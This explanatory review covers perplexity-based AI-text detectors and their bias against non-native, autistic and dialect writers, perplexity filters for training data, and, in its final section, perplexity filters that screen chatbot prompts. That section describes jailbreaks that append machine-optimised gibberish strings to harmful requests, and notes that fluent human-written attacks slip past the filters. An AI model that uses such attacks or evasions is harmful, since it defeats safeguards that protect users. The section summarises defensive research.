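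Detectors can also disagree about a whole genre. *Characterizing the Increase in Artificial Intelligence Content Detection in Oncology Scientific Abstracts* compared three detectors on 15,553 conference abstracts from 2021 to 2023. GPTZero and Sapling gave most abstracts a very low likelihood of AI content, while Originality.ai gave higher scores. A false-positive rate for medical abstracts therefore applies only to the detector, version and cut-off used to measure it.

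## Whether detectors are biased against non-native and autistic writers

A detector can have a low overall false-positive rate and still wrongly flag one group of writers far more often than another. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, reported such a gap for people writing in a second language. In March 2023 they tested seven widely used detectors: Originality.ai, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 output. They used 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have written them.

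On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the eighth-graders' essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have flagged the same three or so essays at most, so the 18 probably had something in common that affected every detector.

Low perplexity may well explain why all the detectors flagged the same 18 essays as AI-generated. Under GPT-2 XL, those essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73. Both groups came from the same forum and the same kind of exam, so differences in age or task are unlikely to explain the gap. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Optics & Photonics News that common English words give an essay a low perplexity, while fancier words make it look human.

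### Rewriting the essays

Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary, which raised their perplexity and cut the average share flagged from 61.2% to 11.8%. Only one essay still triggered all seven detectors. When ChatGPT simplified the eighth-graders' essays to resemble non-native writing, their perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

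The first experiment is more informative. ChatGPT had partly written the revised TOEFL essays, so the detectors should have flagged more of them, but they flagged far fewer. Wording must have affected the results more than authorship did. The increase for the eighth-graders' essays could reflect simpler wording, ChatGPT's involvement or both. ChatGPT may also have changed more than the vocabulary, so neither experiment completely isolates the effect of perplexity.

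The same weakness also helped machine-written text avoid detection. The best detector caught all 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but after ChatGPT rewrote them in literary language, no detector caught more than 13%.

Liang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in professional writing, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. The submission deadline was before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity (p = 0.035). This evidence is weak because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. An author's country is also only a rough guide to their native language.

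### Other explanations for the gap

The difference between 61% and 5% is too large to be due to chance. With 91 essays, the 95% margin of error around 61% is about 10 percentage points. The small sample is more of a problem for generalising, since essays from one Chinese forum cannot represent everyone who writes English as a second language.

The two groups of essays also differ in more than the writers' native language. TOEFL candidates answer a set question under time pressure, and many practise standard structures beforehand. Eighth-graders write less formally and probably make more spelling mistakes, which tend to raise perplexity. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing exam prose with children's prose. The experiment included no TOEFL-style essays by native speakers, which would have helped separate these explanations. The paper also mentions a near-zero false-positive rate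 on American college admission essays, but most of the 70 essays came from a website's collection of successful examples, which are probably more distinctive than ordinary student writing.

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI-text detectors to schools, objected that the TOEFL essays were too short. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, reports that Turnitin criticized the study for relying largely on 91 texts of under 150 words and claimed that its own detector showed no such bias on larger collections of longer texts. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe a slightly different claim, that the gap was significant only in texts below Turnitin's 300-word minimum.

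Turnitin tested its own product, which was not among the seven detectors, so its result doesn't contradict theirs. Length also doesn't explain why a perplexity-based detector would flag the TOEFL essays more often. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity, which should have made those essays look more human. But scores for short texts also vary more, so a school that follows a minimum length will avoid some errors.

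Ardito concluded in 2023 that there was not yet enough evidence to call AI-text detectors biased, although bias would not be surprising. That was reasonable for detectors in general, but the evidence of bias was already strong for the seven detectors and this kind of essay.

### A larger test on exam essays

Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE graduate admissions test, avoided the mismatch between tasks. They trained detectors on 10,000 essays by GRE candidates and 10,000 by ChatGPT, all answering the same 50 questions. Their best detector was almost 100% accurate on essays it had not seen, and they found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

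This detector also used perplexity under GPT-2, along with measures of grammar, vocabulary and style. Low perplexity therefore need not lead to biased results. A detector trained on thousands of real exam essays, including essays by non-native candidates, can learn how predictable human answers to those questions usually are. A cut-off chosen using other kinds of writing does not account for that predictability.

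Schools cannot easily copy this approach for coursework. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), another ETS researcher explains that exams are an easier setting because the questions and time limits are fixed, supervisors watch the candidates, and many authentic answers are available. Hao considers accurate detection in open settings unsolved.

This work still uses perplexity. Hao used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of GRE essays written by several generations of OpenAI models, up to GPT-5. The detectors used each essay's overall perplexity and how it was distributed across sentences, and they performed very well on essays from the model they were trained on.

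### Czech learners have higher perplexity

Non-native writing is not always more predictable. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native schoolchildren. It also compared 29 essays by proficient non-native speakers with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18.

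They scored each essay with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, and left out the first 50 tokens, where the model has little context. The table shows each group's log-perplexity, which they call entropy, and the false-positive rates of three detectors. The last two rows are for the English essays that Liang and colleagues had used.

| Essays | Log-perplexity | Word-count classifier | RobeCzech classifier | Plagramme |
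|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, non-native learners | 3.48 | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Czech, native children | 3.19 | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Czech, proficient non-native | 2.97 | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Czech, native, aged 16–18 | 2.85 | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| English, TOEFL | 2.50 | – | – | 23.1% |
| English, eighth-graders | 2.99 | – | – | 0.0% |

The essays by learners of Czech were harder to predict than those by native children, with a perplexity of about 32 versus 24. The two smaller groups differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The original finding held for the English essays when they were scored with the same model, with a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the eighth-graders' essays.

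Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to two opposite effects. A limited vocabulary makes a learner's text easier to predict, while grammatical and spelling errors make it harder. Czech words take many different endings, which gives learners more chances to make mistakes. Proficient writers' lower scores fit this explanation. *Who Writes What* (2025) also suggests that the risk may depend on proficiency, since a detector could flag beginners for their errors and advanced learners for their polished writing.

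If the scores follow bell curves with the means and spreads that Al Ali and colleagues measured, a perplexity cut-off that flags 5% of the eighth-graders' essays also flags about 27% of the TOEFL essays. Under the same assumption, a cut-off that flags 5% of the native Czech children's essays flags only about 3% of the learners' essays. Perplexity alone can produce a large gap in English, but not the seven detectors' full gap between 5% and 61%. GPT-2, which most of those detectors used, might separate the two groups of English essays more than Llama does.

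The Czech comparison has some of the same limits as the English one. Many of the native writers were children, and the researchers matched the two large groups by length, not by topic or age. The proficient non-native writers mostly spoke other Slavic languages, so Czech may have been easier for them than for most learners.

### Three kinds of Czech detector

None of the three detectors was consistently harsher on non-native writers. The first is a simple classifier based on which words a text contains. The second is a fine-tuned version of RobeCzech, a Czech language model of the same type as RoBERTa. The third, Plagramme, is a commercial product whose workings are secret.

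RobeCzech initially seemed biased against learners, wrongly flagging 47.6% of their essays and 28.4% of the native children's. The researchers then found that the children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false-positive rate for the children's essays rose to 57.6%, higher than the learners' rate. The figures in the table come from a later version, which the researchers trained with random characters and spacing to make it less sensitive to such details.

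A detector that flags two groups at similar rates can still be unfair to use if it wrongly flags many texts from both. RobeCzech flagged about three quarters of the essays by proficient non-native writers and about two thirds of those by the older native students. The word-count classifier flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Plagramme was far more accurate, but the researchers tested it on at most 100 texts from each collection. Its rates of 2% and 1% represent two essays and one essay, too few to rule out a small bias.

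Within collections of human or generated text, the detectors' scores correlated only weakly with log-perplexity, with average correlations no stronger than 0.2. This is partly to be expected for Plagramme on Czech essays, because it gave nearly all the human texts low scores, leaving little variation for perplexity to explain.

### The same texts before and after editing

Researchers can avoid differences between writers by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. Park and colleagues did this with 135,389 texts that non-native English speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Native speakers edited the texts between 2018 and 2025. Company rules allowed the editors to use software to help find mechanical errors but not to rewrite sentences. About half of the orders were for academic editing, and more than a third were for admission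 documents.

In the texts from before ChatGPT, native editors slightly lowered the perplexity of non-native writing on average. If that writing had been too predictable, their edits should have raised it. Professional editors correct mistakes and replace odd phrases with conventional ones, so this result fits the Czech explanation better than the English one. It is also further reason to doubt that academic writing by non-native authors is generally more predictable than that of native speakers, although the study had no native authors for comparison.

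The log-likelihood detector flagged nearly every text in this study because of where the cut-off was set. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged texts scoring above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, a score of 0.5 corresponds to an average log-probability of −5 per token, or a perplexity of about 148. Nearly all ordinary prose has a lower perplexity than that, so editing could hardly raise the share of texts flagged.

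Other detectors left more room for change. The table gives false-positive rates for texts from 2018 to 2022. The first two detectors use a language model's token probabilities, and the other three are classifiers trained on human and machine writing.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
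| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Editing more than halved MAGE's false-positive rate but increased those of Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+. The paper's full results show a larger drop in MAGE's rate over the same period, from 21.9% to 8.9%. MAGE's scores fell by 0.214 in the most heavily edited fifth of texts and by 0.032 in the least edited fifth.

The MAGE results are the best evidence here that a detector penalises non-native wording. But the experiment measures the effect of editing, not the difference between native and non-native authors, and native speakers' unedited drafts might have scored just as badly. The changes in false-positive rate also depend on the cut-off, although Park and colleagues claim they don't, because a different cut-off would change how many texts cross it after editing. Only the changes in score are independent of the cut-off.

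### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics have said that people or detectors mistook their writing for AI output. Chambers and Kelley describe a professor who was accused in 2023 of sending AI-generated emails. They also describe a student, whose case Bloomberg reported in 2024, who thought her formulaic style had led to a false accusation. Clinical descriptions of autistic language use terms such as "formal" and "repetitive", which might suggest low perplexity, but others mention invented words and unusual phrasing.

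Chambers and Kelley tested the claim on 59,947 Reddit posts from 2010 to 2024, using one post per author. One group of posts came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the other came from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They removed posts from the general group if the author also appeared in the autism group or the text mentioned autism. They scored all the posts with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector.

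The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the other posts. Adjusted for length, perplexity and other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. The other posts were longer on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on the first 300 words of 33,216 longer posts. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the adjusted odds were 50% higher for the autism forums.

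This is a difference of about five posts in a thousand. It may be real but have a cause other than autism, since the forums also differ in topic and probably in their members' ages. On the other hand, some members of the autism forums are not autistic and some members of the general forums are, which would usually make a true difference look smaller, as Chambers and Kelley point out.

Low perplexity does not explain the difference, because the posts from autism forums had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher. Posts with lower perplexity were more likely to trigger the detector in the first experiment, but perplexity had no significant effect in the second, where all the texts had the same length.

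The type of text seems to matter far more than the group of writers. The RoBERTa detector that wrongly flagged 93.1% of the texts from the editing company is also a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. Unless the two teams set it up differently, the same kind of detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts. A difference of half a percentage point on Reddit therefore cannot predict how often autistic students would be falsely accused over essays, and results from a 2019 detector are weak evidence about current products. When Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a second, free detector, it gave exactly the same scores as OpenAI's, so some old detectors may still be in use under other names.

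### How far perplexity explains newer detectors' errors

The best evidence on a newer English detector comes from Plagramme's results on the 2023 essays, where it wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of those by eighth-graders. That gap is much smaller than the average for the seven early detectors, the best of which flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Still, about a quarter of the TOEFL writers would have been wrongly suspected. Al Ali and colleagues conclude that commercial detectors perform well without bias, which fits their Czech results better than Plagramme's results on these essays.

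Perplexity can't explain this remaining gap. The correlation between log-perplexity and Plagramme's scores on the English essays was between 0 and 0.04. A detector that relied on low perplexity should show a clearly negative correlation. Plagramme may respond to some other feature of exam essays, or of second-language English, that its training data did not cover well. This result comes from one product and one small set of essays, and detectors such as those at ETS still use perplexity directly.

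There is good evidence that low perplexity caused false positives in the English detectors of early 2023, but it explains only part of the gap between native and non-native writers. Non-native writing does not always have low perplexity, and there is little evidence that low perplexity causes the errors of newer commercial detectors.

Many non-native writers may now be more likely to be flagged for using AI to polish their prose than for their own wording. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) discuss a test on letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human-written, but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), who took part in the original research, reply that this happened regardless of the authors' language background. Du and Koga object that the study treated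 authors at American institutions as native speakers, although many may have grown up elsewhere.

In 2023, polishing the TOEFL essays with ChatGPT had the opposite effect and cut the flagged share by four fifths. Liang and colleagues warned then that non-native writers might have to use AI to keep their work from being mistaken for AI writing. The two studies used different texts, instructions and detectors, so comparing them does not show a trend. But a student who polishes an essay with AI today could cause a detector to flag it when it would have accepted the original, and the school would then have to decide whether polishing breaks its rules.

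Evidence of how someone wrote a text depends less on their style than a detector's score does. Ardito describes a student who disproved an accusation in 2023 with drafts that Google Docs had saved automatically, and another who needed a lawyer and a linguist to get the case dropped. Hao recommends recording keystrokes, pauses and revisions in supervised exams, because people who compose an essay leave different traces from those who paste or copy one.

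## Dialect and informal writing scored as low quality

Filters for training data treat high perplexity as a sign of poor text, so they can reject writing that is normal for the people who produce it but rare in the data the scoring model was trained on. AI-text detectors have the opposite problem, since they wrongly flag human writing that is too predictable.

The best-studied example is African American English, which has its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. In "he be working", "be" marks a habitual action. A model trained mostly on edited standard English gives "be" a low probability after "he", even though the sentence sounds normal to speakers of the dialect.

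In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with DeepMind's Gopher and five smaller models of the same family, ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. They compared perplexity on tweets aligned with African American English and tweets aligned with White English. The African American English tweets had higher perplexity under all six models. Larger models predicted both collections better, but the two perplexities fell at roughly the same rate, so the ratio between them stayed about the same.

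The two collections contain different tweets, so part of the gap may come from differences in subject or in the names mentioned. Comparing two versions of the same message controls better for these differences.

### Newer models and the same tweets in standard English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 tweets from the African American collection into standard American English. It split each tweet and its translation into an opening and a continuation, then measured how well six open models predicted each continuation after each opening. All six gave the standard continuation a lower perplexity, even after an opening in African American English.

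The models were also asked to choose the better continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The table gives results for 2,000 held-out pairs, and its last column shows how often each model chose the dialect continuation after a dialect opening.

| Model | Perplexity, African American English | Perplexity, standard English | Dialect continuation chosen |
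|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 85.8 | 20.6 | 32.6% |
| Phi-4 | 123.9 | 26.7 | 39.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 82.8 | 23.3 | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 133.4 | 56.3 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 142.8 | 28.1 | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 41.3% |

Perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high for the dialect, a difference of 0.9 to 1.6 nats per token. Llama, the largest model, had the lowest perplexity on both versions, but its ratio, 4.4, was one of the higher ones. The gap again did not clearly shrink with model size.

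Gemma's choices are less reliable than the perplexities. It chose the dialect continuation 63.4% of the time in the main part of the audit but only 42.9% on the held-out pairs. With 2,000 pairs, chance would explain only two or three points of this difference of about 20 points.

The perplexity gap probably overstates the effect of dialect, because people wrote the tweets and Gemini wrote the standard versions. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and translation may also clean up spelling and abbreviations unrelated to dialect. The researchers had Gemini translate the standard versions back into African American English to check that the meaning was preserved. Scoring those back-translations would show how much of the gap remains when Gemini wrote both versions.

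Grammar seems to matter, since the models' preference for standard English was strongest for tweets with clause-level features of the dialect, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The researchers reduced the bias by adding a "dialect direction" to the models' internal activity. They calculated this direction from the average difference between the dialect and standard English versions of many tweets. Adding it lowered the perplexity of the dialect by 3.5% to 13.3%. Even after the largest improvement, Phi-4's perplexity was 107.4 on the dialect and 27.9 on standard English.

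Dialect can also affect what a model predicts about the writer. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "dirty". Every dialect feature the researchers examined, including the habitual "be", evoked such stereotypes. They found that a general bias against nonstandard English could not adequately explain these associations. Perplexity therefore measures only part of how a model treats a dialect, and closing the perplexity gap might not remove the prejudice.

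### How a perplexity filter sorts web pages

The CCNet pipeline, which Wenzek and colleagues built in 2019, shows what happens when perplexity becomes a measure of quality. It processes a monthly snapshot of Common Crawl in four steps:

1. Remove paragraphs that also occur elsewhere in the snapshot. Duplicates make up 70% of the text and include menus, cookie warnings and contact details.
2. Identify the language of each page, and discard the page if the classifier's confidence is 0.5 or lower.
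3. Divide the text into tokens and compute the perplexity of each paragraph with a model trained on Wikipedia in the same language.
4. Split each language into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail, from the lowest perplexity to the highest.

The scoring model is a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, based on how often such sequences occur in Wikipedia. Kneser-Ney smoothing reserves some probability for sequences that never occur there. The model is much simpler than GPT-2 but very fast. Scoring took about 13% of the processing time in the pipeline's main stage, less than dividing the text into tokens took.

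A few informal words can raise a comment's perplexity substantially. Suppose a 20-token comment would have an average loss of 6 nats per token, and so a perplexity of 403, if all its words were common in Wikipedia. If three of the tokens are instead slang or phonetic spellings with a loss of 12 nats each, the average rises to 6.9 nats and the perplexity to 992.

One advantage of a 5-gram model over GPT-2 is that it predicts each token from only the previous four, so a long sentence gets about the same perplexity every time it recurs. A page that repeats an ordinary sentence forty times scores roughly the same as a page that contains it once, whereas under GPT-2 its perplexity would approach 1. The filter therefore neither rewards nor penalises this kind of repetition.

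Wenzek and colleagues considered perplexity a relatively good proxy for quality. News and other well-written text received low perplexities, and pages stuffed with keywords received high ones. But the high-perplexity group also contained valid text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, including blog comments that resemble speech and specialist forums full of jargon.

For this reason they did not delete any text based on its score. They thought some text in the tail could be useful for particular applications, so the pipeline only sorts the text, and whoever builds a training set can choose what to keep. A developer who keeps only the head discards two thirds of the text in each language. The bands are relative, so a third of a language's text falls in the tail however good it is.

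### Whose pages score worst

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined which websites such filters would remove. They found 10.3 million English-language sites in Common Crawl with a page on which the owners describe themselves. From these descriptions, they extracted each site's topic, the owner's occupation and location, and whether the owner was a person or an organisation. They then scored one other page from each site, chosen at random, with ten filters, including CCNet's Wikipedia model.

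To compare the filters, they simulated a lenient rule that removes only the worst-scoring tenth of pages and a strict one that keeps only the best-scoring tenth. If a perplexity filter's scores were unrelated to topic, the lenient rule would remove 10% of the pages in every group and the strict rule would keep 10%. The table shows the five topics that lost the most pages under the lenient rule and the five that kept the most under the strict one.

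| Topic, lenient rule | Pages removed | Topic, strict rule | Pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 24% | Law | 24% |
| Online shops | 23% | Universities and research | 20% |
| Industrial equipment | 21% | Religion | 19% |
| Consumer products | 21% | Music | 18% |
| Furniture and jewellery | 20% | Film | 17% |

Occupations show a similar pattern. The lenient rule removed 17% of pages from jewellery designers' sites, 16% from lighting designers' and 15% from fashion designers'. The strict rule kept 30% from law clerks' sites and 26% from litigators'. Pages from occupations with higher pay and prestige also scored better on perplexity, though the researchers call the relationship with prestige small. Their pay and prestige ratings come from the United States.

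Lucy and colleagues read samples from topics that the filters often removed. Many low-scoring pages listed product names or specifications, and the original pages had probably relied on pictures. Removing such pages takes little good prose out of the training data, but it may leave the model with less knowledge of visual trades.

The lenient perplexity rule removed 11% of organisations' pages and 8% of individuals', although the researchers had expected filters to favour organisations, which can pay for professional editing. Individuals also had significantly better average perplexity scores than organisations in 94% of the topics, so the large number of shops among the organisations cannot fully explain the difference. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with more items that are not words. A personal blog in full sentences is more like Wikipedia than a company's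 catalogue is, so informality alone does not give a page the worst scores.

The perplexity filter seems to respond more to a page's form than to its subject. Lucy and colleagues compared how the filters ranked the 50 topics and found that perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.86 with a tool that measures how confidently a page can be identified as English, but only 0.38 with a classifier that was also trained on Wikipedia.

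This study does not show how many pages in African American English a perplexity filter would remove, because the researchers deliberately left out race and did not examine dialects. Their cut-offs still allow a rough comparison. The best tenth of pages had perplexities below about 268 and the worst tenth above about 2,226, a difference of 2.1 nats per token. (The paper's appendix swaps these two cut-offs, apparently by mistake, since a low perplexity is the good score.) If the 5-gram model had a dialect gap of 0.9 to 1.6 nats, like the newer models in the 2026 audit, switching dialect could move a page much of the way from the best tenth to the worst. Nobody has shown that the gap is that large for this model and for whole web pages.

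### A trained classifier with similar preferences

The best-known evidence of social bias in these filters comes from a classifier that does not compute perplexity. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied a copy of the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, which was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

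Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, and also where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

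The classifier also gave lower scores to text with informal features. After adjustment for topic, using "I", "we" or "you" in an opinion article lowered its score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling the article's length raised it by about 9. The score was a poor guide to other kinds of quality. It did not distinguish factually reliable news sources from unreliable ones, and prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

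Like the classifier, a perplexity filter favors text that resembles a chosen reference collection, so it may well have similar biases. But the correlation between the two Wikipedia-based methods is 0.38, which is too weak to assume that findings about the classifier also hold for perplexity.

### Cut-offs for languages with little text

A perplexity filter needs a separate cut-off for each language. Wenzek and colleagues found that perplexities were tightly clustered in some languages and spread out in others. They had more than 40 times as much Wikipedia text for their English model as for their Gujarati one, and suspected that such differences in size, rather than the quality of the web pages, were the cause. Each language also had its own tokenizer, which makes perplexities harder to compare. A single cut-off could therefore reject most pages in a language just because its Wikipedia is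 small.

Splitting every language into equal thirds avoids this problem but assumes that all languages have the same share of good pages. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, set the cut-off with reference texts instead. They work at Krutrim, an Indian AI company, and used the method on 540 billion tokens of AI-generated training text in ten Indian languages. They proceeded as follows:

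1. Train a 5-gram model on 14.5 million high-quality samples from Wikipedia, two large web collections and earlier generated text.
2. Score a held-out validation set in each language.
3. Set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of those scores by default, and flag any new text with a higher perplexity.

If 1,000 Tamil validation texts are sorted by score from low to high, the cut-off lies between the 800th and the 801st, so the rule flags the top 200 whatever their quality. The share of new text that the filter flags can vary with that text's quality. But if the validation texts are good, the filter has a false-positive rate of 20% on text like them.

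Most of the generated text passed. The cut-off would flag 20% of the validation texts, so a flagging rate of 10% for generated text is low by comparison. This is probably because generated text is more predictable and the scoring model had learned from some of it. Manoj and colleagues nevertheless describe the rates for Tamil and Bengali, which were above 10%, as alarmingly high.

Manoj and colleagues looked into the high rates and found that English names and occasional English nouns were affecting the scores. Many people in India mix English words into their own languages, so the filter is again treating normal writing as a fault. The researchers see this as a weakness of their scoring model. Training the model on text that mixes languages might help more than moving the cut-off, because a looser cut-off would also let more garbled text through.

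### Evidence for filtering and current use

Perplexity filters are appealing partly because they are convenient. They need no labelled examples of bad pages, run quickly on billions of documents, and work in any language with enough reference text. Wenzek and colleagues released models for 48 languages. The filters also catch pages that really are low quality, such as keyword lists that pass the checks for duplicates and language.

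There is some evidence that low-perplexity text is better for training. Wenzek and colleagues trained word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, on each of the three bands. They tested the embeddings on analogies, in which a model completes a pattern such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy".

| Band | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.9 | 65.3 |
| Middle | 74.2 | 62.8 |
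| Tail | 62.0 | 59.9 |

The scores rose from tail to middle to head in both languages. In English, the middle band scored much closer to the head than to the tail, so a developer who discards it along with the tail loses another third of the text for a small gain in average quality. Analogies about capitals and countries also suit encyclopaedic text, so a test on informal conversation might rank the bands differently.

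Wenzek and colleagues also trained BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, on either Wikipedia or the head of the web data. The web version scored an average of 3.3 points higher across four languages on a test of whether one sentence implies another. The gain was largest in Urdu, at 7 points, where the web supplied about twenty times as much text as Wikipedia. In English, where the amounts of data were roughly similar, web text that merely resembled Wikipedia still trained a better model than Wikipedia did, which is evidence against treating resemblance to Wikipedia as quality itself. The results do not show that filtering helped, because no model was trained on unfiltered web text.

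*BhashaKritika* has a similar limit. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered synthetic text performed about as well as one trained on web text, but the experiment did not include unfiltered synthetic text. It also used several filters at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the perplexity filter.

Developers can clean web data without perplexity. For Gopher, Rae and colleagues filtered pages using rules about length, symbols, common words and repetition, then removed near-duplicates. They found that successive stages of cleaning improved the resulting models. Such rules have biases too. When Lucy and colleagues applied Gopher's quality rules to the websites they studied, the rules removed 47% of fashion pages and 19% of legal ones, mostly because the pages were too short. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Gao in which filtering aggressively with GPT-3's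 classifier made models worse at downstream tasks.

It is hard to tell how common perplexity filters are now. *BhashaKritika* shows that developers still used CCNet's basic method in late 2025. Among the earlier projects Lucy and colleagues list, GPT-3, the Pile and Meta's first LLaMA used trained classifiers, while Gopher and RefinedWeb used rules. Lucy and colleagues note that developers of prominent commercial models often publish too little about their data for anyone to reconstruct the filters.

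Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather AI companies did not train on their work at all, so removing text from training data is not always a loss to its writer.

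## Perplexity filters on prompts

Some developers apply the same rule to chatbot prompts and refuse those with very high perplexity. The idea arose in 2023, when automated attacks began to add machine-optimised strings to requests that a chatbot would normally refuse. Many of these strings read as gibberish, so a filter could detect them without analysing the request's meaning. This would work only if normal prompts had lower perplexity, but they range from one-word replies to program code, and some may also score high.

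### A cut-off on GPT-2's perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary prompts came from seven collections, including instructions used to train chatbots, reading-comprehension questions, reasoning problems, Python code and messages people sent to GPT-4.

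Apart from some placeholder prompts that did not work as attacks, all the machine-generated attacks had a perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. Ordinary prompts in proper English generally scored much lower, but some other ordinary prompts had about ten times the perplexity of the attacks.

Alon and Kamfonas rated each filter by its F2 score. If a filter catches TP attacks, misses FN attacks and wrongly flags FP ordinary prompts, then

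F2 = 5 × TP / (5 × TP + 4 × FN + FP)

so a missed attack counts as much as four false alarms. The table compares two plain cut-offs with a classifier that uses both perplexity and the number of tokens.

| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-generated attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier with perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

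A harmful request in fluent language scores as ordinary text because perplexity measures predictability, not intent. The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written attacks in the test set.

The paper gives no false-positive rates for the plain cut-offs, but the F2 scores allow an estimate. The test set had about 26,000 ordinary prompts and 359 working machine-generated attacks. If the cut-off of 400 caught nearly all of these attacks, its F2 score of 87.0% implies roughly 250 false alarms, or 1% of the ordinary prompts. About two fifths of all alarms would then be false, and the share would be much larger where attacks are rarer. A cut-off of 1,000 avoids most of the false alarms but misses about a tenth of the attacks.

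Prompt length helps the classifier because these attack prompts contain a complete request as well as the added string, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. The classifier can therefore accept a three-word message and flag a long prompt with the same perplexity. It detected 355 of the 359 attacks, and its F2 score implies almost no false alarms.

This result probably overstates the classifier's performance. One program with default settings produced all the machine-generated attacks, which were variants of only 67 requests. Variants of the same request probably appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier may have learned the usual length of these particular prompts.

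### Ordinary prompts with high scores

Alon and Kamfonas found that the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were single words and short phrases, especially those with foreign words, mathematical expressions, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Tables probably have high perplexity too, since they are mostly numbers and separators. Dialect can also raise a prompt's perplexity, as it does for web pages. Most false alarms would therefore affect certain users, such as programmers and people who write in languages other than English.

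Messages such as "ok", "continue" and "389" had no valid perplexity because a one-token message leaves GPT-2 nothing to predict. Such replies make sense only as part of a conversation, and scoring them together with the earlier messages might prevent some errors.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) measured false positives on AlpacaEval, a set of normal instructions for testing chatbots. It computed perplexity with five open chatbots of 6 or 7 billion parameters, and set the cut-off for each at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English.

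This filter caught at least 99% of the machine-generated attacks with every model. It also flagged an average of 6.3% of the normal instructions, ranging from 2.7% with Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop about one in ten harmless queries. They suggest that a system respond to high perplexity with further checks instead of refusing immediately.

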